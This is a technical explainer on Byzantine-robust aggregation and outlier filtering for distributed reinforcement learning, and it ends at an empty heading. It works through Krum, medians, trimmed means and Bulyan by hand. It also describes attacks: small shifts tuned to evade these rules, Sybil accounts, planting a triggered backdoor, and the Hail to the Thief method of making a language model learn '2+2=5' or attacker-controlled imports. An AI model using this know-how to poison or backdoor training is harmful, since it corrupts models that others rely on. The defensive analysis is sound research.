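# Byzantine-robust aggregation and outlier filtering for contributions to reinforcement learning

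## Reinforcement learning with untrusted contributors

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and a training step makes well-graded behaviour more likely. The attempts often take most of the computation and can run on many machines at once, so developers have a reason to let outside parties supply them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter language model trained this way. Machines enrolled by outsiders made the attempts, using about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster that did the training.

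Some untrusted contributors may be faulty or hostile. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules combine many parties' contributions so that a bad minority cannot spoil the result. Outlier filtering removes suspicious contributions before they are combined. Most of these rules come from federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, so the rules fit reinforcement learning imperfectly.

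### Policies, rollouts and the policy gradient

A policy is a program's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, such as a prompt and the model's full completion. The reward is the score for that attempt. For mathematics problems, it is commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

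Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that the expected reward J(θ) rises. Write p(τ | θ) for the probability that the policy produces the rollout τ, and R(τ) for that rollout's total reward. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the standard formula for the direction of steepest improvement, the policy gradient:

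∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log p(τ | θ) · R(τ) ]

The first factor, ∇ log p(τ | θ), is the score function, the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of τ fastest. The trainer can't compute the expectation over all possible rollouts, so it draws a batch from the current policy, multiplies each rollout's score function by its reward, averages the products and moves θ a small step along the average. A rollout with reward 1 pushes θ in the direction that makes that rollout more likely, and a rollout with reward 0 contributes a zero vector to the average.

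That estimate is noisy, and trainers usually replace the reward with an advantage: how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the critic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt G times and compares the answers with one another:

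advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a prompt four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on a convention. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5.

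If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the trainer kept collecting rollouts until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong, because their standard deviation is small. One success among sixteen answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.73 for one among four, so a single rare success strongly affects training, whoever sent it.

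Standard GRPO gives each completion a single advantage and applies it to every token, so a sentence that has nothing to do with the answer receives the same advantage as the reasoning that produced the answer. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) identifies this as the root of the security weakness it exploits.

### Byzantine contributors and the plain average

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the procedure, but traitors may do anything, including telling different generals different things. The paper proves that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals if messages are unsigned. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the problem can be solved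 for any number of traitors.

Machine learning is usually an easier case, because one trusted trainer receives every contribution and only has to combine them, so the contributors don't need to reach agreement. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) set out the model that most later work uses. Of n contributors, up to f are Byzantine, and the malicious fraction is α = f/n. Each honest contributor sends a policy update (in that paper, a gradient) that is noisy but correct on average. A Byzantine contributor can send any vector. It may collude, and it may know the other contributors' vectors and the aggregation rule, which is the function that combines the updates into the one the trainer applies. Fan and colleagues add that a contributor may be honest in one round and Byzantine in the next.

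The running example has ten contributors, three of them malicious, so α = 0.3. The trainer may assume that up to three are malicious but does not know which.

If the trainer simply averages, the attackers need only one of their three places. Say that the other nine contributors each send the value 1 for some parameter, and the attacker wants the average to come out at −5. It sends −59:

(9 × 1 − 59) / 10 = −5

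The same calculation works for every parameter at once, so a single contributor can set the average to any value. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Setting the attacker's weight to zero would help, but the trainer would first have to identify the attacker. An attacker who cannot see the other nine vectors has less precise control, but can still dominate the average by sending a large enough vector.

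The breakdown point measures this fragility. It is the smallest fraction of the inputs that somebody must alter to drive a rule's output arbitrarily far from its original value. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the idea to Frank Hampel's work from 1968 onwards, and give 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. With ten contributors, it takes one to break the mean and five to break the median. No rule can have a breakdown point above 1/2 if shifting all its inputs by the same amount also shifts its output by that amount. Suppose five contributors report values around 1.5 and the other five report the same values plus some huge number. It is impossible to tell from the ten numbers which group is honest, and any output is far from at least one group's values.

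The breakdown point measures only unbounded damage. If the trainer clamps every incoming number to the range from −1 to 1, the average never breaks down in this sense, yet three colluding contributors out of ten can still shift it by as much as 0.6. The ceiling of one half also applies only when the trainer has no information beyond the contributions themselves. Davies and Gather remark that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can raise the breakdown point to 1. A trainer who can check a contribution against some independent fact also need not trust the majority.

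### Sending updates or sending rollouts

How much the trainer can check depends mostly on what the contributors send.

In the first arrangement, each contributor generates rollouts privately, computes a policy update from them and sends only the update. Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR for this case. Their motivating example is a group of hospitals that want a common treatment policy but may not share patient records. The trainer receives a vector with one number per parameter. It can measure the vector's length and its distance from the other contributors' vectors, but it can't verify that the contributor generated any rollouts. Blanchard and colleagues considered having every machine redo the computation on the same data, but rejected the idea because repeating the computation would defeat the purpose of distributing it. The trainer is left with robust statistical rules such as the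 median, or Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours.

Contributors can instead send the rollouts themselves and let a trusted trainer compute the gradient, as in INTELLECT-2. An attacker can then influence the gradient only through the text it submits. In a GRPO group of G completions, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3 for a group of ten, so an attack like the −59 is not possible through the reward. The trainer can also regrade the answer and run the assigned policy over the text to check that the text is consistent with it. Rollouts are also smaller to send because they are strings of text, while an uncompressed update has as many entries as the model's weights, which came to 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2. The disadvantage is a loss of privacy, since the trainer sees the full rollouts.

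| | Policy updates | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The whole vector, in direction and length | The text or actions, and which of many attempts to submit |
| What the trainer can check | Length, direction, distance from other updates | The reward, the prompt, the fit with the assigned policy |
| What stays hidden | Whether any real rollout lies behind the vector | Attempts that the contributor discarded, and the purpose of odd but correct text |
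| Example | FedPG-BR (Fan and colleagues) | INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) |

Blagoev and colleagues study a variant without a central trainer. Every node collects everyone's completions, grades them and updates its own copy of the model, so each honest node is in the trainer's position.

Rollouts seem to be the better option for the defender. However, checking where a rollout came from and whether its answer is right does not establish that the model should learn the rest of the text.

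### What attackers want and what they know

The crudest attack aims to stop learning altogether. A Byzantine contributor who controls a plain average can do this at will, and a broken machine can do it by accident. Fan and colleagues count random hardware failures among their Byzantine faults. The damage is usually visible because rewards stop rising.

An attack is harder to notice when it teaches the model an unwanted behaviour while its rewards stay high. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev and colleagues tried to make the model write a fixed phrase in its reasoning, the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, or code that imports a library under the attacker's control. They also tried to make its answers needlessly long, which raises the cost of running it. To do this, the malicious node asked the trained model each question 80 times and dishonestly selected the longest of the best-scoring answers to submit,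 all of them genuine outputs of the model.

Other contributors want to be paid without doing the work. Jaghouar and colleagues guard against machines that cut completions short, generate them with a smaller and cheaper model, or pick easy prompts. These contributors don't want to harm the model and will stop cheating once it costs more than honest work, so they are the only attackers that fines can reliably influence.

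Attackers also differ in what they know. A machine that is merely faulty sends noise, which requires no knowledge of the system. Blagoev and colleagues give their attackers the reward function, the correct answers or unit tests, and worked solutions to the prompts, all of which a participant in an open run could plausibly obtain. Theorists assume attackers know more. Blanchard and colleagues let them see the honest updates before choosing their own, and *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) assumes that faulty machines have complete knowledge of the system. This is pessimistic about the honest updates, which a contributor normally cannot read in time, but realistic about the defence, since a project that publishes its code also publishes its filters. The sensible default is therefore to assume an adaptive attacker, one that knows the defence and shapes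 its contributions to pass. A trainer can still keep its random choices secret, such as which submissions it will check more closely.

### False identities

In every bound on f/n, f and n are numbers of contributors, but a trainer on the internet can count only accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the name "Sybil attack" to one party posing as many. It argued that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, two parties can prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one alone could not. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest admissible participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, it can pass as any number by reusing the same hardware for one identity after another. If each bad party can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties.

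In the running example, the three malicious contributors may be one person with three accounts. If accounts are free, that person can open four more. Seven of the fourteen contributors are then malicious, so α is 0.5 and the median fails, even though the same seven honest contributors are still taking part.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested robust aggregation rules in federated learning across hospitals. An adaptive attack did not affect the rules while the Sybils were a minority. One defence, which judged each update against the median length of all updates, failed with 15 Sybils because the median length was then a Sybil's.

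*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to contributors whose updates are similar and needs no estimate of how many Sybils there are. In the 2018 experiments, it worked even when Sybils outnumbered honest users, and also when they added noise to disguise themselves. In the 2026 hospital experiments, FoolsGold withstood identical Sybils at every share tested, but it failed when each Sybil added enough independent noise. The honest hospitals then resembled one another more than the Sybils did, so the rule down-weighted the hospitals. FoolsGold seems poorly suited to reinforcement learning in any case, because honest contributors all run much the same policy on the same kind of task.

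An assumption that at most three in ten accounts are malicious therefore depends on making a fourth account hard to obtain. The trainer could require a verified identity, hardware that must be busy at the same time as everyone else's, or a deposit that it can confiscate. Even then, accounts may be the wrong unit to count where contributors send rollouts. Blagoev and colleagues point out that two malicious nodes among eight are equivalent to one among four if a quarter of the completions are malicious in both cases. A single honestly registered party with fast enough machines could supply three in ten completions, unless the trainer caps how many it accepts from each party.

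## Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

If the trainer has limited malicious accounts to three in ten and receives ten policy updates, it needs a way to combine them that the three bad ones cannot ruin. The best-known rules have the strongest guarantees when honest updates agree closely, but policy gradients often do not.

### Ten updates worked by hand

For example, a model with two parameters might receive updates from ten contributors. The seven honest contributors, A to G, send updates that average (1, 2). The three malicious contributors all send (−10, −20), which is ten times the honest average in the opposite direction.

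| Contributor | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 2.0) | 0.51 |
| B | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.75 |
| C | (0.8, 2.1) | 0.82 |
| D | (1.1, 2.3) | 0.97 |
| E | (0.9, 1.7) | 1.02 |
| F | (1.3, 2.1) | 0.77 |
| G | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.82 |
| Three malicious | (−10, −20) each | about 1,785 each |

The plain average of all ten is (−2.3, −4.6). A trainer using it would step in the opposite of the correct direction, and more than twice as far as it should.

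Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one of the submitted updates and discards the rest. The trainer scores each update by computing its squared distance to every other update and adding up the n − f − 2 smallest. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. With n = 10 and f = 3, the sum covers five neighbours. Contributor A's five smallest squared distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.18. They add up to 0.51, the lowest score, so Krum outputs A's update, (1.2, 2.0). Each malicious update is identical to two others, but its other three nearest neighbours are honest updates more than 24 units away, so its score is much higher.

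Krum's sum leaves out the distant updates, which matters when contributors collude. Blanchard and colleagues considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Colluders can beat this rule by placing one of their updates at the average of all the updates, because the average minimizes total squared distance. In the example, two attackers could send (−8, −16) and the third (−1, −2). The average of all ten updates is then (−1, −2), so the simpler rule picks the third attacker's update and reverses the honest direction. Krum gives that update a score of about 96 and still picks A.

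The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error rates for both. For the median, the trainer sorts the ten values of a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. For the trimmed mean, it removes a fraction β of the values from each end and averages what remains. Sorted, the values of the first parameter are:

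−10, −10, −10, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3

The median is halfway between 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.85. Trimming with β = 0.3 removes three values from each end and leaves 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, whose average is 0.825. The same steps give a median of 1.9 and a trimmed mean of 1.875 for the second parameter.

These results are a little low because all three malicious values are at the bottom of the list. They shift the median towards the lower honest values, and trimming removes the three highest honest values along with the three malicious ones. Sending −10 million instead of −10 would not change the results, so the attackers can bias them but cannot push them outside the range of honest values.

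The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector. In *MMPG*, Cao and Lai define it as the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has no more pull than a near one. The geometric median has no simple formula, but it can be approximated numerically. Cao and Lai use a lemma that limits how far attackers can move it. If at least a fraction 1 − β of the updates lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 2r(1 − β)/(1 − 2β) of that point. With seven honest updates out of ten, this limit is 3.5r.

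| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2.3, −4.6) | 7.38 |
| Krum | (1.2, 2.0) | 0.20 |
| Median | (0.85, 1.9) | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.3 | (0.825, 1.875) | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | (0.92, 1.78) | 0.23 |

Against crude outliers there is little to choose between the four robust rules. The differences appear when attackers stay close to the honest updates.

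### Bulyan

Krum and the geometric median depend on the overall distance between updates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that this distance does not show whether two updates differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one. Suppose honest updates typically lie a distance s from the true gradient in a model with d parameters. Each parameter is then off by about s/√d. A malicious update can put the whole distance s into one parameter and match the honest average in all the others. That parameter is then off by √d times the normal variation, or 1,000 times in a model with a million parameters.

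Their remedy, Bulyan, has two steps:

1. The trainer runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly. Each time, it moves the winning update out of the pool and into a selection, until the selection holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter separately, the trainer finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each parameter of the result then stays, on average, within the order of s/√d of any honest contributor's value. Bulyan requires a large honest majority, with n ≥ 4f + 3, so that it selects at least 2f + 3 updates, of which only a minority can be malicious. In their 2018 tests on two image datasets, with 30 honest and 9 malicious workers, Bulyan was as accurate as an average of the honest updates alone, while an attack on a single parameter reduced Krum's accuracy. Later attacks instead spread small errors over every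 parameter.

### How many malicious contributors each rule allows

| Rule | Requirement | Largest f at n = 10 | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Median | f < n/2 | 4 | Its breakdown point of 1/2 |
| Trimmed mean | f/n ≤ β < 1/2 | 4 | Yin and colleagues |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 | El Mhamdi and colleagues |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | El Mhamdi and colleagues |

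Bulyan needs at least fifteen contributors to tolerate three malicious ones, so it can't be used in the running example, which has ten. Three is the most Krum can tolerate among ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises Krum's limit to f < n/2 by counting n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2. This version also picks A from the ten updates above.

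The trimmed mean tolerates four attackers only if the trainer sets β to 0.4. It then averages just the two middle values of the ten, which makes it identical to the median. The median needs no estimate of f, which helps a trainer who doesn't know how many accounts are malicious.

Krum discards six good updates in the example. MultiKrum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 7, it would average A to G and return (1, 2), the exact honest average. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proves that MultiKrum with the extra neighbour is robust for any m up to n − f. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, later derived upper and lower bounds on MultiKrum's worst-case error. They note that practitioners had long preferred it to Krum, and cite several experiments in which it was more robust and trained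 faster.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

A rule that always outputs zero has a perfect breakdown point and teaches the model nothing. Yin and colleagues therefore asked how accurate a robust rule can be. In their setting, n contributors each hold k independent data points, and a fraction α of the contributors are Byzantine. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the errors are at most:

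median: α/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k

trimmed mean: α/√k + 1/√(nk)

The error is the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum). For smooth non-convex losses, the same expressions bound how small the gradient becomes during training.

The first term, α/√k, is the error attackers can add. An honest contributor's gradient has noise of about 1/√k, and attackers can shift the result by roughly a fraction α of that. The second term, 1/√(nk), is ordinary sampling error, which would remain without attackers. The third term, 1/k, appears only for the median and comes from skewness. If honest values have a long tail on one side, their median differs from their mean.

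With n = 10, α = 0.3 and k = 100, the three terms are 0.030, 0.032 and 0.010. With k = 4 they are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.25, so the skewness term becomes the largest. These figures omit the constants, so they show only how the terms scale. Raising the number of contributors to 1,000, with k = 100 and the same malicious fraction, would cut the sampling term to 0.003 but leave the attackers' term at 0.030. The attackers' term would shrink only if each contributor computed its update from more data. Yin and colleagues also show that, for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

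The assumptions are demanding. The median's theorem requires bounded skewness, and the trimmed mean's requires extreme gradient values to be exponentially rare. The median's theorem also has a stricter condition than f < n/2. Even with no attackers, the number of contributors must exceed about four times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm. Ten contributors training a neural network are far too few. Four attackers among them still can't move the median arbitrarily far, but the theorem doesn't bound the median's error in this case.

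The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its bound grows with the number of parameters, d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), by the same four researchers, gives the attackers' term as α√d/√k for the median and αd/√k for the trimmed mean. A factor of √d is natural because the length of a noise vector grows as √d when each parameter has the same noise. The extra √d in the trimmed mean's bound is a weakness of the analysis, and later work removed it.

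In a 2018 test with 40 machines and a simple digit classifier, Yin and colleagues had two machines train on false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. Accuracy with the plain average fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. All the machines held random shares of the same dataset, which favours the defence.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied honest contributors whose data differ. They measure a rule by a coefficient κ such that, for any number of parameters, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' variance (their average squared distance from their own average). No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 in the running example. The honest updates A to G have a spread of 0.32 (the square root of their variance), so no rule can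 guarantee an error below √0.75 × 0.32 = 0.28 for every set of updates with that spread. The rules had smaller errors above only because the attack was crude.

Allouah and colleagues found that the trimmed mean's κ shrinks towards zero as f does, while the κ of Krum and both medians does not. With no attackers to guard against, the trimmed mean removes nothing and equals the plain average, but Krum still discards all updates except one. To remedy this, they replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, before applying the rule. In the example, the seven nearest neighbours of every honest update are A to G, so all seven become (1, 2), and Krum and the median both output (1, 2).

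### Krum's second condition

People often quote Krum's guarantee as 2f + 2 < n, but Blanchard and colleagues' theorem has a second condition. The noise in the honest updates must be small compared with the true gradient g:

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient and √d · σ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from it. The factor η depends on n and f:

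η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

For n = 10 and f = 3:

η² = 2 · [ 7 + (3 × 5 + 9 × 6) / 2 ] = 2 × 41.5 = 83

So η is about 9.1, and the true gradient must be more than nine times as long as the typical noise.

The condition comes from the case where Krum picks a malicious update. That update must have scored at least as well as every honest one, so the distances among honest updates limit how far it can be from the true gradient g. This limit is loose when honest updates are far apart. The update −g, which would undo the learning step, is 2‖g‖ away from g. When the noise is several times ‖g‖, honest updates are often further from g than −g is, so distance alone gives no reason to reject −g.

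Even the tidy example fails the condition. If (1, 2) is the true gradient, its length is 2.24 and the noise is 0.32, a ratio of 7, which is below the required factor. Krum could still choose well because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The factor is clearly pessimistic, since it is 4.5 even with ten contributors and no attackers. It rises to 59 with a hundred contributors, thirty of them malicious. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it could be smaller.

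Bareilles and colleagues show that, for the version of Krum with one extra neighbour, κ is at most (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), or 10.2 in the running example. The output then lies within 3.2 spreads of the honest average. The average of the seven honest updates also has some error, so the output lies within about 3.3 noise lengths of the true gradient. For this version, a ratio of 3.3 is therefore enough for the output to point broadly the right way on average, and the running example meets that condition. For MultiKrum with m = 7, the worst-case distance from the honest average is between 1.7 and 2.8 spreads.

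The noise also limits where training ends up. Blanchard and colleagues prove only that Krum brings the model to an "almost flat" region, where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice. A reinforcement learning run on a hard task may start there, because a policy that almost never succeeds has a gradient close to zero.

### Why policy gradients are noisy

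Fan and colleagues say that Byzantine-robust methods from supervised learning, where gradients come from a fixed dataset, do not transfer directly to policy gradients, partly because policy gradients have high variance. Attacks can hide in this noise, so their method, FedPG-BR, combines a filter with variance reduction.

Krum's condition is harder to meet when rewards are sparse. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the trainer uses no baseline, and the policy succeeds with probability p. Each contributor averages k rollouts. Failures contribute zero vectors, so the update depends on how many rollouts happen to succeed. In the best case, all successful rollouts push the parameters in the same direction by the same amount, and the ratio of gradient to noise is √(kp/(1 − p)). For this ratio to exceed η, each contributor needs more than η²(1 − p)/p rollouts per update.

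| Success rate | Rollouts needed at η = 9.1 | Rollouts needed at 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83 | 11 |
| 10% | about 750 | about 100 |
| 1% | about 8,200 | about 1,100 |

Real successes vary, which adds noise and raises these numbers. A good baseline can lower them, sometimes by a lot. Still, a hospital with a few hundred patient records can't produce thousands of fresh rollouts for every step.

When contributors send far fewer rollouts, Krum and the median can discard the only useful update of a round, even without a clever attack. At a success rate of 1% and 16 rollouts each, a contributor has a 15% chance of seeing any success, so on average about one of the seven honest contributors sends a non-zero update and the other six send zero vectors. Those six are identical, so each has a Krum score of zero, and Krum outputs the zero vector. The median is also the zero vector.

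Long rollouts make the problem worse. The score function of a rollout is a sum of one term per action, and a single final reward multiplies the whole sum. Suppose only one action in a rollout of T actions affected the outcome. The other T − 1 terms average to zero over many rollouts, but in any finite batch they add noise. If the terms are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, the squared noise grows in proportion to T, and so does the number of rollouts a contributor needs to keep the noise at a given level.

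### A median rule for policy gradients

Cao and Lai's MMPG (median-based multi-agent policy gradient) applies the geometric median directly to reinforcement learning. A central controller collects policy gradients from n agents, fewer than half of them Byzantine. Each honest agent computes its gradient from N rollouts of length T. The controller multiplies each gradient by n, because the objective is the sum of the agents' losses, and takes a step along the geometric median of the scaled gradients.

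The proof assumes that losses are bounded, that the policy's score function and its derivatives are bounded, and that the controller knows f. It concludes that, with a probability that depends on n, f and the noise level allowed, the squared gradient length averaged over K steps is at most:

(a constant)/K + 2 · C · σ_N² + 2 · σ_T²

The first term vanishes as training continues. The second reflects the noise in the agents' gradients, multiplied by the geometric median's factor C = 2(1 − β)/(1 − 2β), where β must lie between f/n and 1/2. With three attackers in ten, C is above 3.5, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1/2. The third term comes from cutting rollouts off after T steps. The last two terms do not shrink with more training, although Cao and Lai describe the result as convergence to a stationary point. MMPG has no condition like Krum's, but noisy gradients still weaken its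 guarantee through σ_N.

The proof also requires every honest agent's gradient, multiplied by n, to be close to the gradient of the total loss. That is reasonable if all agents have the same loss, but the model gives each agent its own. If the losses differ, more rollouts do not close the gap between the scaled gradient and the total gradient, so σ_N has to stay large enough to cover it.

Cao and Lai (undated; latest reference from 2022) tested MMPG on a simulated navigation task with five agents, each with its own landmark to reach. Two of the agents were attackers, which sent either their true gradient with the sign reversed or a random vector. The ordinary policy gradient method failed to learn under both attacks, while MMPG's average reward improved. Neither attack was tailored to the geometric median, so the experiment does not show how MMPG would perform against an adaptive attacker.

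## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

An attacker who knows that the trainer uses Krum or a median has no reason to send an outlier like (−10, −20). *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which colluding contributors all shift their updates by the same small amount, so their updates stay closer to the average than many honest ones. The trainer has no outlier to remove, and the small shifts add up from round to round.

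### How large the shift can be

Honest values of a parameter differ because each contributor works from different data or rollouts. Let μ be their mean and σ their standard deviation. The attackers all send μ − zσ, and they want the largest z at which the median still lands on their value. For that, their f identical values and the honest values further out must together make up just over half of the list. The number of honest values they need is

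s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about s of the n − f honest values lie beyond μ − zσ when

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

With 24 attackers among 50 contributors, s is 26 − 24 = 2, so Φ(z) = 24/26 = 0.923 and z is about 1.43. In the running example, with 3 attackers among 10, s is 6 − 3 = 3, so Φ(z) = 4/7 = 0.571 and z is about 0.18. z depends on the number of contributors as well as the malicious fraction. With 300 attackers among 1,000, z rises to 0.56, because the attackers need only 201 of the 700 honest values (29%) instead of three out of seven (43%).

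An early version of *A Little Is Enough* has (n − s)/n on the right-hand side, which gives 1.75 for 24 attackers among 50. A reviewer suggested the form above in the paper's published NeurIPS 2019 reviews. That form is correct because only honest contributors can supply the s outlying values.

In the two-parameter example, the three attackers would now send (0.95, 1.97), while the honest updates A to G average (1, 2). Krum scores each malicious update 0.18 and A 0.25, so it picks a malicious one. That update is closer to the honest average than any honest update, and no test based on distance could single it out. It also does no harm in this one round, since its error is 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the honest update Krum chose before.

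The small shift is weaker against the median than the crude attack. It gives a median of (0.95, 1.98), compared with (0.85, 1.9) when the attackers sent (−10, −20). But the small shift is harder to detect, and the same update works against several rules.

### How a small shift reverses the update

The shift becomes harmful when the true gradient is weak compared with the noise. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and for each one the honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the true gradient is 0.0001. The attackers shift every parameter's value by 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.00018, against the gradient. If Krum selects their update, the trainer applies 0.0001 − 0.00018 = −0.00008 to every parameter, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

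The length of a vector with a million equal entries is 1,000 times the size of one entry, so the gradient has length 0.1 and the shift has length 0.18. A typical honest update is about 1 away from the true gradient, which makes the shift hard to see among the honest updates. But the shift accumulates over many rounds. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 rounds, it would move the model 10 units forwards and the shift would move it 18 units back. The noise in the average of the seven honest updates has length 0.38 per round, but it adds up to only about 3.8 over those rounds because it points in a new direction each time.

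Krum can also select updates with shifts much larger than 0.18. Let S be the typical distance of an honest update from the average. With many parameters and independent noise, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2S², while that between a malicious and an honest update is about (1 + z²)S². Identical malicious updates are at distance zero from each other. With ten contributors, three of them malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours, so a malicious update scores 3(1 + z²)S². An honest update scores 10S² once z exceeds 1. Krum therefore selects a malicious update until z reaches about 1.5. Baruch and colleagues note that a single contributor sending the shifted update can be enough against Krum, because it outputs only one update.

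Attackers can estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest updates by doing the honest computation on their own machines, provided that they control a "representative portion" of the contributors. One reviewer asked what portion counts as representative. Three machines estimate μ poorly, with an error of about 0.58σ, but this error changes from round to round while the attackers' shift stays the same.

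In the published version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues say the attack requires high enough variance among honest gradients. Reinforcement learning probably meets that condition more often than image classification, because policy gradients are noisy.

### The 2019 experiments

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack in 2019 with 51 contributors on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). Their CIFAR10 network had about a million parameters and reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. The table gives the results with 20% of contributors malicious and z = 1. The paper reports percentage drops, which must be relative to 59.6%, so the accuracies in the table are approximate.

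| Rule | Relative drop | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the attack. If 24% of contributors shift their updates by 1.5σ, the average moves by 0.36σ. A trainer still can't rely on plain averaging, since an attacker could use one account for a crude attack and the rest for the subtle one. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step shrinks the pool, so 12 attackers among 51 contributors can become 12 among the 27 updates it selects. With Krum, the model lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of contributors were malicious.

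The tests used z values of 1 and 1.5, which are larger than the formula allows. For 12 attackers among 51, the formula gives 0.36, or 0.60 in the paper's own version. The malicious values were still well inside the honest range, but the argument about controlling the median does not explain the damage to the trimmed mean.

A second experiment used a much smaller shift, with z = 0.2, close to the 0.18 of the running example. Twelve of 51 contributors tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal. They wanted the model to assign any picture with a bright square in one corner to a class they had chosen. On CIFAR10, it did so for 81% to 95% of such pictures under the three robust rules and for 7% under the plain average. On the easier MNIST task, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time under the robust rules. A trainer watching only overall accuracy would have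 noticed little, since accuracy on normal pictures fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% on CIFAR10 and by less than one point on MNIST.

One reviewer thought that a few small datasets and a single set-up were too little evidence. Another asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their assumptions. The second objection is fair when applied to the theorems, because Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be several times longer than the noise, and in the million-parameter example it is ten times shorter than the noise. But the experiments used ordinary training runs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, also warns that the guarantees of robust rules may rest on assumptions that real learning problems often do not meet.

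### Attacks tuned to the aggregation rule

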